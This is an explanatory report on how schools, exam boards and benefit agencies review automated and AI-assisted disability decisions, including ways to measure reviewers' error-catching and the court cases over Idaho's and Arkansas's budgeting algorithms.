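Two federal laws govern most of these decisions. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) covers children who have one of 13 kinds of disability and need special education because of it. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act bans disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, including all public schools and most colleges. Section 504 alone would normally cover a student with diabetes who needs no special teaching. *The Rights of Students with Disabilities Under the IDEA, Section 504* (Graber and Dragoo, 2024) reports that about 7.6 million children received services under the IDEA in 2022–23, and nearly 1.4 million public school students received help under Section 504 alone in 2017–18.

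Under the IDEA, the school convenes a team that includes the parents and writes an individualized education program (IEP), which sets out the child's goals and services. Section 504 requires a group that includes people who know the child, understand the evaluation data and know the placement options. The group usually records its decisions in a "504 plan". The Section 504 rules do not expressly require the parents to take part, though the US Department of Education urges schools to involve them. Leaving them out seems unwise, because they may be the only people who know how the child copes at home.

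Both laws require an individual decision because students with the same diagnosis can need different things. The U.S. Department of Education's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a diagnosis alone does not qualify a student under Section 504. The condition must substantially limit learning or another major life activity, and the group has to draw on several sources, such as test results and teachers' recommendations, to reduce the risk of error. The group may not rely on presumptions about a class of disabled people, but a language model given only a student's diagnosis has little else on which to base a decision.

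A tool can also easily misapply some of the legal rules. When the group decides whether a student has a disability, it must disregard the benefit of medication and of most equipment. A tool might classify a student as not disabled because the record says "diabetes well controlled with insulin", which is a legal mistake even though it sounds like common sense.

Public schools must also look for students who may have a disability, even if no parent asks. A student can therefore go without support that no one requested or refused, and a review of refusals alone would miss that student.

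The IDEA does not apply to colleges, where students usually have to request accommodations themselves. Under Section 504, a college must provide the adjustments a student needs for an equal opportunity, unless they would fundamentally alter the programme or impose an undue burden. The rule about a knowledgeable group applies to schools, so a college can leave the decision to one person, typically in its disability office, who may never have seen the student in class. This makes college decisions more like the wheelchair case, so it makes sense for the reviewer to read the evidence and record a judgement before seeing any recommendation.

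### How teachers use AI to draft plans

Schools use automated tools to screen students for speech or learning disorders and to draft plans, while examination boards use them to sort accommodation requests. The best figures are on drafting and come from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, reported in Education Week (2025). In that survey, 57% of special education teachers said they had used AI to help with IEPs or 504 plans in 2024–25, up from 39% a year earlier. The survey included 275 of these teachers, so the 57% could be off by about six points either way even if the sample was random. The increase is probably real, though, if the previous year's sample was of similar size.

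Much of this use is for tasks smaller than writing a whole plan. Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs* (2025) reports that teachers also used AI to summarise plans, identify trends in students' progress and choose accommodations. Choosing accommodations is the closest of these to an eligibility decision, but a wrong summary of a student's progress can do as much harm if the team treats it as evidence. Government Technology reports that 15% of teachers used AI to write a plan in full, nearly double the previous year's share. That is about 41 people in the sample, and the figure does not show what share of all plans AI wrote or how carefully anyone checked them.

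Research on the quality of AI-assisted plans is fairly encouraging. A literature review in NASET's *June 2026* (2026), an issue of a journal for special education teachers, found that AI may improve the goals less experienced teachers write, while experienced teachers often wrote equally good goals with or without it. The review also lists less individualized plans and overreliance on the tool among the risks. Michigan Public (2026) mentions research from two universities showing that AI can help teachers write plans when they use it appropriately.

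A well-written goal can still be wrong for the student. Someone who has never met her can judge whether a goal is specific and measurable, but not whether she already reached it last year. The teachers a draft helps most may also be the least able to spot its faults.

Education Week warns that teachers break student privacy laws if they enter data such as test results into unsecured platforms. But a teacher who keeps the student's records out of a public chatbot will get a more generic draft, so the group reviewing it will have more to correct.

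### Three examples from rescinded federal guidance

In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, guidance on how schools' use of AI could lead to discrimination. The department has since rescinded it and keeps it online only for historical purposes. Each of its hypothetical examples described a complaint that could have led the office to open an investigation, not a case in which it had found discrimination.

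The guidance never had the force of law, and the statutes it was based on remain in effect. A school that did what the examples describe could still violate Section 504 or the IDEA, but it can no longer use the guidance to predict what the office will investigate.

In example 16, a district lets its schools write 504 plans with a generative AI tool but has no policy on checking the plans. One school generates plans for all its students with diabetes and implements them without review. Staff tell parents that AI makes more effective choices than people. The parents find that the plans are almost identical and some do not fit their children's needs. The district leaves the matter to the school.

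This school skipped the group decision that Section 504 requires. If the group had signed the plans without reading them, the paperwork would have been in order, but the children would have received the same plans. The problem might also have been harder to challenge, because the Office for Civil Rights examines schools' procedures but generally does not evaluate a plan's content. Parents who dispute the content can ask for a hearing.

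In Example 19, a district screens students for speech and language disorders with an AI application and consults no specialists. The application wrongly flags students who are still learning English and misses several who have a disorder. The district refuses to evaluate anyone the application did not flag, unless the parents pay for a private diagnosis.

If the district hired a speech-language pathologist to check the flagged students, she would correct the false flags but never meet the students the application missed. She would also need to see a random sample of unflagged students, and any students whose parent or teacher was worried. Requiring a private diagnosis makes the application's mistakes most harmful to families who cannot afford one.

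In example 20, a district's software learns from past IEPs to recommend placements, and its data includes students' race. The district had placed Black students in separate settings more often. The software recommends separate settings for most Black students and more integrated teaching for white students with similar needs. A teacher complains, but the principal replies that the school lacks the resources to review every IEP.

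Reviewing every IEP might not be enough, because a recommendation for a separate classroom can look reasonable on its own, especially to a reviewer used to the district's past decisions. The district would have to compare recommendations for students with similar needs to detect racial disparities. Removing race from the data would not necessarily solve the problem, since other information, such as a student's previous placement, can reflect the same history.

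### Examination boards' online systems

In the UK, examination boards use fixed rules to answer most requests for accommodations, which they call access arrangements. Their joint body, the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), runs a shared system, Access Arrangements Online. A school's special educational needs coordinator normally submits the request. According to JCQ's *Access arrangements online Frequently Asked Questions*, the system responds instantly in about 90% of cases, either approving or refusing the request.

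| Who decides | Requests |
|---|---|
| The school | Some arrangements, such as supervised rest breaks |
| The online system | Most other requests, including 25% extra time |
| Staff at an examination board | Exemptions, more than 25% extra time, practical assistants, remote invigilation, and multiple timetable changes that require overnight supervision |

If the system refuses a request, it gives the reason. The coordinator can refer the case to the board if she believes there are extenuating circumstances, and the board replies within ten working days. She can then appeal to the board against its decision.

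Letting software refuse requests is more defensible here than in a wheelchair programme, because someone at the school who knows the student has already assessed their needs. But the coordinator cannot override a refusal. If "extenuating circumstances" means something unusual, the referral route has the same weakness as Australia's planned route for exceptional cases in aged care, because a rule can be wrong about many students in ordinary circumstances.

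It is also unclear whether these instant refusals are solely automated decisions under UK data protection law, because the regulator's draft guidance does not settle whether decisions made by applying a complex set of fixed rules count.

The system decides without access to the evidence, which the school keeps on file for JCQ's inspectors. If someone at the school enters a wrong test score, the system may approve a request it should have refused, and nobody will notice unless an inspector checks the file.

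Nobody seems to know how often the system's decisions are wrong. The *Regulatory report* (2025) from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, gives no rate of wrong approvals or refusals. It found no systemic evidence of misuse, but it did find that the official statistics counted some students twice and included others who sat no exams that year. Chantler-Hicks reports in *Ofqual probe finds exam extra time figures wrong for years* that the old figures showed three in ten pupils with extra time. Ofqual's revised estimate for 2024–25 is between 16.6% and 25.5%. The range is wide because the exam boards' data do not always show whether a record is a duplicate or whether the student was taking exams that year.

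In 2024–25, between 22.4% and 32.1% of exam students in independent schools had approval for extra time, compared with between 14.6% and 22.0% in state secondary schools. Tes' *The growing gap between private and state students on exam time* (2026) reports that the gap has since widened. Independent schools may be getting approvals for students who do not need them, or state schools may lack the staff to assess everyone who does. Part of the gap could also reflect a real difference in need.

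JCQ's inspectors check the evidence behind approved requests, so they can find students who should not have extra time, but not students whose school never applied. Ofqual wants the boards to strengthen these inspections and choose which schools to inspect according to risk. The boards could also assess a random sample of state school students who have no access arrangements, which would show how many should have them.

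In the US, the College Board, which runs the SAT, announced in December 2016 that it would automatically approve most accommodations for students who already had them in a school plan and used them in school tests. If those rules still apply, a mistake in an AI-drafted school plan could carry over into the SAT. A student whose plan wrongly includes extra time might get it automatically, while one whose plan leaves out breaks she needs would have to make a separate case for them.

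### Checking a plan for a student with diabetes

The student, her records and the drafted plan in this example are invented. The student is 12 and takes insulin for type 1 diabetes. Her blood sugar sometimes falls dangerously low, and she then needs sugar quickly. A teacher has asked a language model to draft a 504 plan for her, giving it only her age and diagnosis.

The group consists of her mother, class teacher and PE teacher, the school nurse and the Section 504 coordinator. Before anyone opens the draft, they read the doctor's orders, the nurse's log and the teachers' notes, and list what she needs. They then check the draft line by line.

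| Line in the draft | What her records show | Mark | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She may drink water and use the toilet at any time | The doctor asks for both | Generic but right | Keeps it |
| She may have a snack when needed | Six of her last eight lows came within an hour of PE | Generic | Has the PE teacher check her level before class and keep glucose tablets in the gym |
| She will test her blood in the nurse's office before lunch | She wears a sensor that sends readings to her phone | Wrong | Lets her keep the phone with her, including in tests |
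| She will go to the nurse if she feels low | She often does not feel a low, and the doctor says she must not walk alone during one | Wrong | Has staff respond to the sensor's alarm and treat her where she is |
| She will have 50% extra time in all tests | She works at normal speed, but lost 20 minutes of a maths test to a low | Wrong | Stops the clock until she has recovered |
| Nothing | The doctor has prescribed an emergency injection, but the nurse works only Monday to Wednesday | Missing | Arranges for two trained members of staff to cover Thursday and Friday |
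| Nothing | Her class has an overnight trip in May | Missing | Names an adult to carry her supplies and respond to alarms at night |

Only one of the draft's five lines survives unchanged. The generic line about snacks is true but would not tell a PE teacher what to do. The two missing items are the hardest to find by reading the draft, because nothing in it points to them. The group catches them because it listed the pupil's needs beforehand, and because the nurse knows which days she works and the class teacher knows about the trip.

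Replacing the extra time is the group's least certain change. It fits the records, but stopping the clock for 20 minutes will not be enough if her concentration stays poor for an hour after a low. The class teacher should watch for this, and the group should reconsider if it happens.

Suppose the same five people instead receive the draft at the end of a long meeting. Every line would suit some student with diabetes, so nothing looks absurd, and they sign. The school's file then contains the same five signatures as it would after a careful check. One day after PE, the student's blood sugar drops and she does not notice. A teacher sees that she looks pale, opens the plan and sends her alone to the nurse's office on a day when the nurse is not there.

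The school should keep the marked-up draft with the final plan, so that anyone who later questions the plan can see what the group compared and changed. It should also compare its plans for students with diabetes with one another, as the parents in the federal example did. The lines about water and toilets may well be the same in all of them, but if the lines about exercise, equipment and emergencies also match, the group should go back to each student's records.

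## Testing whether the review catches errors

To learn whether reviewers catch errors, an agency has to establish the right answer in at least some cases. The signatures on a school's plan don't show whether anyone checked carefully, and neither does an agency's log of confirmed refusals. Most agencies start with measures that don't require knowing the right answer, because their software already records them.

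### Override rates, time per case and agreement

Draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority recommends starting by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an algorithm's results, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. A rate near zero over hundreds of cases is a good reason to look more closely, but a higher rate is much harder to interpret.

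Suppose, as before, that reviewers in the assistive-technology programme catch 40% of the tool's 450 wrong refusals and reverse 2% of its 2,550 correct ones. All figures for the programme are invented. The table compares these reviewers with reviewers who override the same number of refusals at random, and with reviewers who confirm every refusal.

| Reviewers | Overrides | Correct overrides | Wrongful refusals left | New wrongful approvals |
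|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 40%, reverse 2% | 231 (7.7%) | 180 | 270 | 51 |
| Override at random | 231 (7.7%) | about 35 | about 415 | about 196 |
| Confirm everything | 0 | 0 | 450 | 0 |

The first two groups have the same override rate, but the second, random group makes more errors than there would be with no review at all. The programme could tell the groups apart by having someone decide the overridden cases again. About 78% of the first group's overrides would prove correct, compared with 15% of the random group's. That check would still miss the 270 wrong refusals that the first group confirmed.

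The override rate also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If the invented programme corrected a misread rule and wrong refusals fell from 450 to 150, equally skilled reviewers would make only 117 overrides (3.9%). A manager who saw the rate halve might conclude that the reviewers had stopped paying attention.

Time per case can reveal reviews that are too fast to be real, such as a 40-page file reviewed in 20 seconds. It cannot show what a slower reviewer did with the time, which is another reason to log the documents she opens. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers some indirect support for this. It tested an AI model that checked financial drafts with planted errors. The model caught none of the errors when it could not look anything up, 32% with one look-up, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The test used only 25 faulty drafts at each level, and people may behave differently.

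High agreement between reviewers does not show that their decisions are accurate. Two reviewers who confirm every refusal will always agree. If each instead overrides 7.7% of cases at random, they will still agree on about 86% of them, because both confirm nearly everything. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy when both reviewers work from the file without seeing the recommendation. If they often disagree under those conditions, the criteria may be too vague.

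### A blind second review of real decisions

In a blind second review, an experienced reviewer decides a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the tool's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample contains the errors the tool makes in practice, in their usual proportions. The agency can also reopen any wrongful refusals she finds, so the test helps some applicants.

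In the invented programme, reviewers confirm 2,769 refusals, of which 270 are wrong. A second review of 200 of the confirmed refusals would take 100 hours and find about 20 wrong ones. Allowing for chance, the programme could infer that between 7% and 15% of its confirmed refusals were wrong, affecting roughly 180 to 410 people. If it also checked the overrides and found 180 correct, it could estimate that reviewers catch between 30% and 50% of wrong refusals.

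The agency should also sample approvals and any cases the tool did not flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food assistance, using assumed error rates. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review. Adding ordinary review still helped when the AI flagged all the detectable errors, raising the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error.

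Like Medicare's auditor, a second reviewer who has only the file will miss whatever it leaves out, so she should phone some of the applicants. She can also be wrong, so a third person should settle disagreements without knowing which reviewer made which decision.

### Published results from unemployment insurance

No agency appears to publish how often its reviewers catch an eligibility tool's errors. The closest routine check is in US unemployment insurance, where investigators have re-examined random samples of denied claims since 2001. According to the US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, each state samples 150 cases for each of three types of denial, and the department publishes the results every year.

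*Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an issue brief for an organisation that advocates for workers, reports that 11.26% of denials for insufficient earnings were improper nationally in 2023, compared with 25.58% in California and 34.81% in Georgia. These figures cover state decisions regardless of how staff and software produced them. A state could use the samples behind these figures to test its reviewers if it recorded what its tool had recommended in each case.

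This review isn't blind, because the investigators start from the case file and look into the reason for the denial. They also did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of the 2024 cases, depending on the type of denial, so they may have missed some errors that an interview would have uncovered.

O'Rourke's brief reports that California's denials for insufficient earnings had an overall error rate of 97.45%, but most of those errors were procedural and the denial itself was right. An agency should therefore count faulty procedure and wrong results separately. The brief also reports that about 6% of these denials nationally were improper when the state had not recalculated the claim, compared with 12% or 56% when it had, depending on whether it had considered an alternative period of earnings. Recalculated claims were probably harder to begin with, so comparing reviewed cases with unreviewed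 ones can make a useful review look harmful.

### Seeded cases

The agency can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by placing test cases among the real ones, each with a known correct answer and a wrong recommendation. It should also include test cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

A hospital study shows that planting test cases in routine work can work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes how researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to one hospital's routine screening over nine months. The cases had fictitious names and numbers, and the researchers kept them out of the official results. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read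 the same 100 cases in a test session, they missed 12%.

Evans and her colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how rare cancer was in routine work, where about one mammogram in 100 showed it, compared with one in two in the test session. The comparison was imperfect because the radiologists knew during the session that they were in a study. But an agency that tests its reviewers in a training room, with errors in half the files, will probably overestimate how well they catch errors in routine work. In the invented programme, adding 100 wrong and 100 right recommendations to the year's refusals would raise the share of errors only from 15% to about 17%.

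Reviewers may still recognise test cases that look artificial. Airports routinely project images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage, and under EU rules many retrain staff who miss too many of these images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% contained visible flaws or unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The average detection rate at the airport studied was 88%, which may overstate how well staff find real weapons. An agency can reduce this problem by building test cases from old files in which the tool made a mistake, and changing the names and dates.

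The agency should score both whether the reviewer noticed a problem and whether the final decision was correct. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, but they revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%). They also caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so the agency would learn little about how reviewers handle subtle errors from a test that used only glaring ones.

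The test must not harm real applicants, so the agency should never plant an error in a live application, and its software has to stop a seeded case before anyone sends a letter or orders equipment. In the invented programme, reviewing 200 seeded cases would take 100 hours. The programme should add those hours to its review budget, or applicants will wait longer. It should also tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are.

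### How many cases a small agency needs

A catch rate from a few cases is imprecise. The Wilson interval gives the range of true catch rates that are reasonably consistent with the result:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of planted errors that reviewers caught, *n* is the number planted, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 errors, the formula gives 0.407 ± 0.131, or about 28% to 54%.

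| Errors caught | Share caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| 80 of 200 | 40% | 33% to 47% |

The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts the same margin around *p*, works badly when errors are rare. A U.S. Department of Labor specimen report on denied claims gives one rate as 0.76% ± 1.48, a range that includes impossible negative values. That rate corresponds to one improper denial in 131 cases, for which the Wilson interval is about 0.1% to 4.2%.

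A small agency needs about 100 planted errors to estimate its catch rate to within ten percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% after a redesign, it would need about 100 before the redesign and another 100 afterwards. But ten are enough to detect a serious failure, because reviewers who catch none of them are very unlikely to be catching even a third of the tool's errors.

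If the agency has only 300 recommended refusals a year and 15% are wrong, planting 100 errors in one year would raise that share to 36%, and reviewers might become unusually alert. It would do better to spread the test over several years or pool results with similar agencies. The formula also assumes the cases are independent, so the agency learns less from giving one reviewer ten versions of the same mistake than from giving them ten different mistakes.

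These results apply only to the tool the agency tested. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that reviewers were significantly better at catching false matches from some algorithms than from others, even when the algorithms were about equally accurate. Stricter settings produced fewer errors, but the remaining ones were harder to spot. An agency that updates its tool should therefore test its reviewers again, even if the new version is more accurate.

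### Isolating automation bias

Automation bias is the gap between reviewers' catch rates with and without the recommendation, so a low catch rate alone does not show it. To measure the gap, the agency can give two groups of reviewers the same set of past cases. The first group sees the recommendation on half of the cases and the second group sees it on the other half, so nobody decides a case twice.

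If reviewers caught 70% of errors without the recommendation and 40% with it, as in the invented programme, about 42 wrong recommendations in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. At the programme's normal error rate of 15%, each condition would need 280 files and take 140 hours. Putting errors in half the files would reduce the number to 84 per condition, but would probably make reviewers more alert than usual.

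Hiding the recommendation may not be enough if reviewers can guess it. Under the plan suggested for the invented programme, 3,000 of the 3,700 files that reach reviewers are recommended refusals. The test should therefore contain about as many recommended approvals as refusals.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison on live court cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's bail recommendation in a random selection of cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The judge made mistakes equally often in both groups. Most of the agreement would have happened without the tool, so the 75.5% figure alone wouldn't show that the judge was deferring to it.

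This kind of test can miss changes that build up over months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed how people change as they get used to a tool. They show that assigning the tool case by case biases the result if, for example, automation bias grows with use, because reviewers carry their habits into the cases they decide without it. They propose that some reviewers always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. Comparing reviewers who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether using it had weakened the first group's skills.

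An agency with six reviewers cannot fill all those groups. It could repeat the matched-case test every year with new cases and see whether the unaided catch rate falls.

### Discretionary cases and differences between groups

Many decisions about need have no agreed right answer. The agency can ask three experienced assessors to decide each test case independently, without seeing the recommendation, and seed the test only with cases on which all three agree. These will tend to be the clearer cases, so the measured catch rate will overstate the real one. Where the assessors disagree, the agency can still check whether the reviewer's award falls within the range of theirs. An award outside that range deserves a closer look, even if nobody can say what the correct award is.

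An average can also hide review failures that affect only some people. The UK regulator ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which concerns recruitment, describes a manager who weighs up successful candidates' answers but rejects low-scoring candidates with a click. An agency should therefore report results separately for refusals and approvals, and for applicants with different disabilities or languages.

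These comparisons need more cases than agencies usually have. Suppose reviewers in the invented programme catch 4 of 20 planted errors in cases with an interpreter and 76 of 180 in other cases. The rates are 20% and 42%, but the confidence interval for the first runs from 8% to 42%, so the difference could be chance. The programme could plant more errors in interpreter cases, or give different reviewers two versions of the same file, only one of which mentions an interpreter. The second method would not work for disabilities, because changing the disability can change what the applicant needs.

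Sometimes the agency never collected the data. NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023) says that measuring improper denials by race, gender or language would require more data collection. The federal forms for denials based on earnings or on how a job ended have fields for sex and ethnicity, but none for language or disability. Even with those fields, a sample of 150 cases of each type per state would include very few people from most minority groups.

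### When to redesign the review, suspend the tool or review less

There is no accepted minimum catch rate for a review. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that defining "effective" oversight under the EU's AI Act remains a challenge. In its *Human review* guidance, the ICO leaves the numbers to each organisation but expects a documented test plan with a sample size, a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance. The agency should set these before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it found.

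The table suggests rules for the invented programme. Its thresholds are invented too.

| Test result | What the programme does |
|---|---|
| Reviewers override wrong refusals about as often as right ones | Stops relying on the review as a safeguard and redesigns it immediately |
| The whole interval for the catch rate is below 50% | Redesigns the review, then repeats the seeded test |
| Reviewers catch clearly more errors without the recommendation | Hides it until they have recorded their own judgement |
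| Reviewers do less harm overall without the tool | Suspends the tool |
| The tool repeatedly fails one group of applicants | Suspends it for that group until someone fixes the fault |
| A blind review of 300 approvals for inexpensive equipment finds no errors | Reviews fewer of them, but keeps a random sample |

Under these rules, catching 20 of 50 planted errors would not settle whether to redesign the review, because the interval extends to 54%. Catching 80 of 200 would settle it, because the larger sample gives a narrower interval around the same 40% rate. The programme should treat a poor score as a problem with the review before it blames a particular reviewer, because someone who catches three of ten errors may be as good as a colleague who catches six.

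The programme can suspend the tool when about 30% of its recommended refusals are wrong, which is the break-even point worked out earlier, or at a lower rate if it considers wrongful refusals more harmful. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, wants oversight of high-risk processing to be "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe", but allows lighter checks where the risk is low (EDPS, 2026). This is a good reason for a wheelchair programme to suspend the tool on weaker evidence than it would need to cut back reviews.

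The ICO also suggests having a manual process ready in case the tool fails. In the invented programme, deciding all 10,000 applications by hand would take 5,000 hours a year instead of the planned 1,850. Without extra staff, the programme would have to decide urgent cases first, and it might keep using the tool for the kinds of equipment where tests had found few errors.

Even if reviewers find no errors in 300 approvals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.3%. Reviewing fewer cases may also have legal consequences, because in the UK any approval that nobody checks could count as solely automated.

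## Telling applicants the reasons and hearing appeals

Even a review that the agency tests regularly will miss some errors. In the invented assistive-technology programme, reviewers confirm 270 wrongful refusals a year. It is then mostly up to the applicants to get these mistakes corrected, and they can do so only if the refusal letter is specific enough to dispute.

### What a refusal notice has to say

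The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set a useful test in *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a dispute over home care. The agency must give its reason "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense", according to the ruling as quoted by Courthouse News.

The table compares two notices refusing the same speech device to a man who lost most of his speech after a stroke. The man and both notices are invented.

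| What he needs to know | Useless notice | Useful notice |
|---|---|---|
| The facts used | "We assessed your needs." | "A therapist's report of 4 March says you make your needs known by pointing at a picture board." |
| What decided the case | "You do not meet our criteria." | "We fund a speech device only if a simpler aid does not meet your daily needs. We decided that the board does." |
| What could change the result | Nothing | "Examples of things you cannot communicate with the board. You, your family or a therapist can send them." |
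| Whether a tool was involved | Nothing | "Software recommended this refusal. A reviewer read the report and agreed." |
| How to appeal | "Telephone us within 28 days." | "Write, email or ask someone to contact us by 30 June. We can provide a free helper and a copy of your file." |

The man's sister sees the date in the useful notice and realises that he was still in hospital then, among nurses who had learned his signs. She now knows to send evidence that at home he can't use the board to call a doctor or talk to a stranger. The useless notice is accurate, but she could only reply to it that her brother does need the device. It also instructs him to telephone, which he can't do because he cannot speak.

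If the notice mentions the tool, the family can ask which answers the tool used. An agency whose reviewers see only a recommendation cannot copy the sentence about the reviewer, because it would be false. Where reviewers record the page that supports each answer, as in the wheelchair procedure, most of the notice is already written.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also entitles people subject to automated decisions covered by Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet invoked trade secrets.

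The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

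An accurate explanation may identify nothing the applicant can change, for example if it says that she would have qualified had she been ten years younger. She could still use it to challenge the rule itself. An agency should therefore tell applicants which facts counted most, including those they cannot change, and separately tell them what new evidence it would consider.

### Idaho's budget tool

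Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare runs a Medicaid programme that helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in institutions. Participants sued in January 2012 after the department cut their budgets. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the department at first called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

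The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the tool worked. An assessor visited the participant and usually a relative or guardian, filled in a form about needs such as feeding and toileting, and copied the answers into a computer. Each answer raised or lowered a starting budget. One woman's started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 when the assessor entered her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. It then exported the result straight into her notice.

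The department had built the tool from poor data. It began with 3,512 participants' records and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Hundreds of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one gave a participant's budget as $24 million. In the end the software used 733 records, 21% of the original number. The department argued that this was still a statistically significant sample, but a large enough sample can be unrepresentative, and its own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

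Officials estimated that the tool set budgets too low for 10% to 15% of participants. They knew it needed recalculating every year but had not done so, and they had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. The department had also abolished a step in which a person reconsidered the tool's figure. While that step existed, 62% of budgets went up after reconsideration. This suggests that the step worked, though 62% is not the tool's error rate.

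The appeals that remained were much weaker. A programme manager first reviewed the file and could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase that neither the law nor the department defined. If she refused, the participant learned the outcome but not the reason. A hearing officer could then send the case back to the official who had decided it, but could not change a budget or approve a service.

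Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence at the hearing, because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. Assessors added scores spread over many pages and copied them by hand onto worksheets, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Without the booklet, a participant could not prove that the assessor had added the scores wrongly.

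In March 2016, the court held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, in breach of their constitutional right to due process. It gave the department 90 days to produce four plans:

1. to let participants see the parts of the booklet they needed and use them in an appeal;
2. to make sure that everyone had a suitable person committed to helping them before the department confirmed a cut;
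3. to define "health and safety" and say what evidence would prove it;
4. to improve the tool and test it regularly.

The court also rejected the department's third attempt at a budget notice, in which assessors would have ticked a box to say that they had "observed or verified" a change in the participant. If an assessor had relied on someone else's comments, the participant might never have found out who had made them or what that person had said. The court suggested separate boxes, with a compulsory explanation of how the assessor had verified the change. Agencies that build notices from tick-boxes could easily make the same mistake.

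The parties settled, and the department agreed to replace the tool, with a target of 2019. The publisher of the new assessment would not let participants see its user's manual. According to the ACLU of Idaho, a magistrate judge ruled in August 2023 that keeping the manual from people even during appeals "defies logic". The publisher then stopped working with Idaho. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared the candidate tools, but nobody seems to have foreseen this problem. An agency buying a tool should get the publisher's written agreement to disclosure before signing a contract.

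In the *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge in the US District Court for the District of Idaho found the department in contempt because it had decided to delay the new system without asking for more time. He called the contempt finding a close question, since the department had made serious efforts, and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The Idaho Legislature's January 2026 memo, *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*, says the department has had to go "back to square one".

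Fourteen years after the lawsuit began, Idaho still had no replacement, but participants had gained protections. Budgets stay at the highest level each person has had since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, and the state trains and pays people to help with budget appeals.

### Arkansas's care hours

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide at their discretion how many hours a week a carer would visit elderly and physically disabled people on Medicaid. In January 2016, the state began setting the hours with an algorithm that grouped people by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most could then get fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*, whereas one of the earlier programmes had allowed up to 56.

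Seven people sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Justia's summary of the state supreme court's first ruling. The harms they described included going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment, according to another summary, by Midpage (2017). *ARChoices*, a guide for clients from their lawyers, Legal Aid of Arkansas, says senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm. If so, the officials could hardly have explained its results to the people affected.

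The tool also contained mistakes. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software vendor had used a version that failed to account for diabetes problems, and that faulty coding for cerebral palsy had produced wrong results for hundreds of people. Applicants could have spotted either mistake if their notices had listed the conditions the tool had counted.

The state courts, however, decided the case on how Arkansas had adopted the tool. In February 2017, a judge stopped the department from reducing the seven plaintiffs' hours. The supreme court upheld his order that November and agreed that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the department's own appeals first. In May 2018, the judge barred the algorithm statewide because the public notice of the new rules had not mentioned the change in method. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* gives the same reason.

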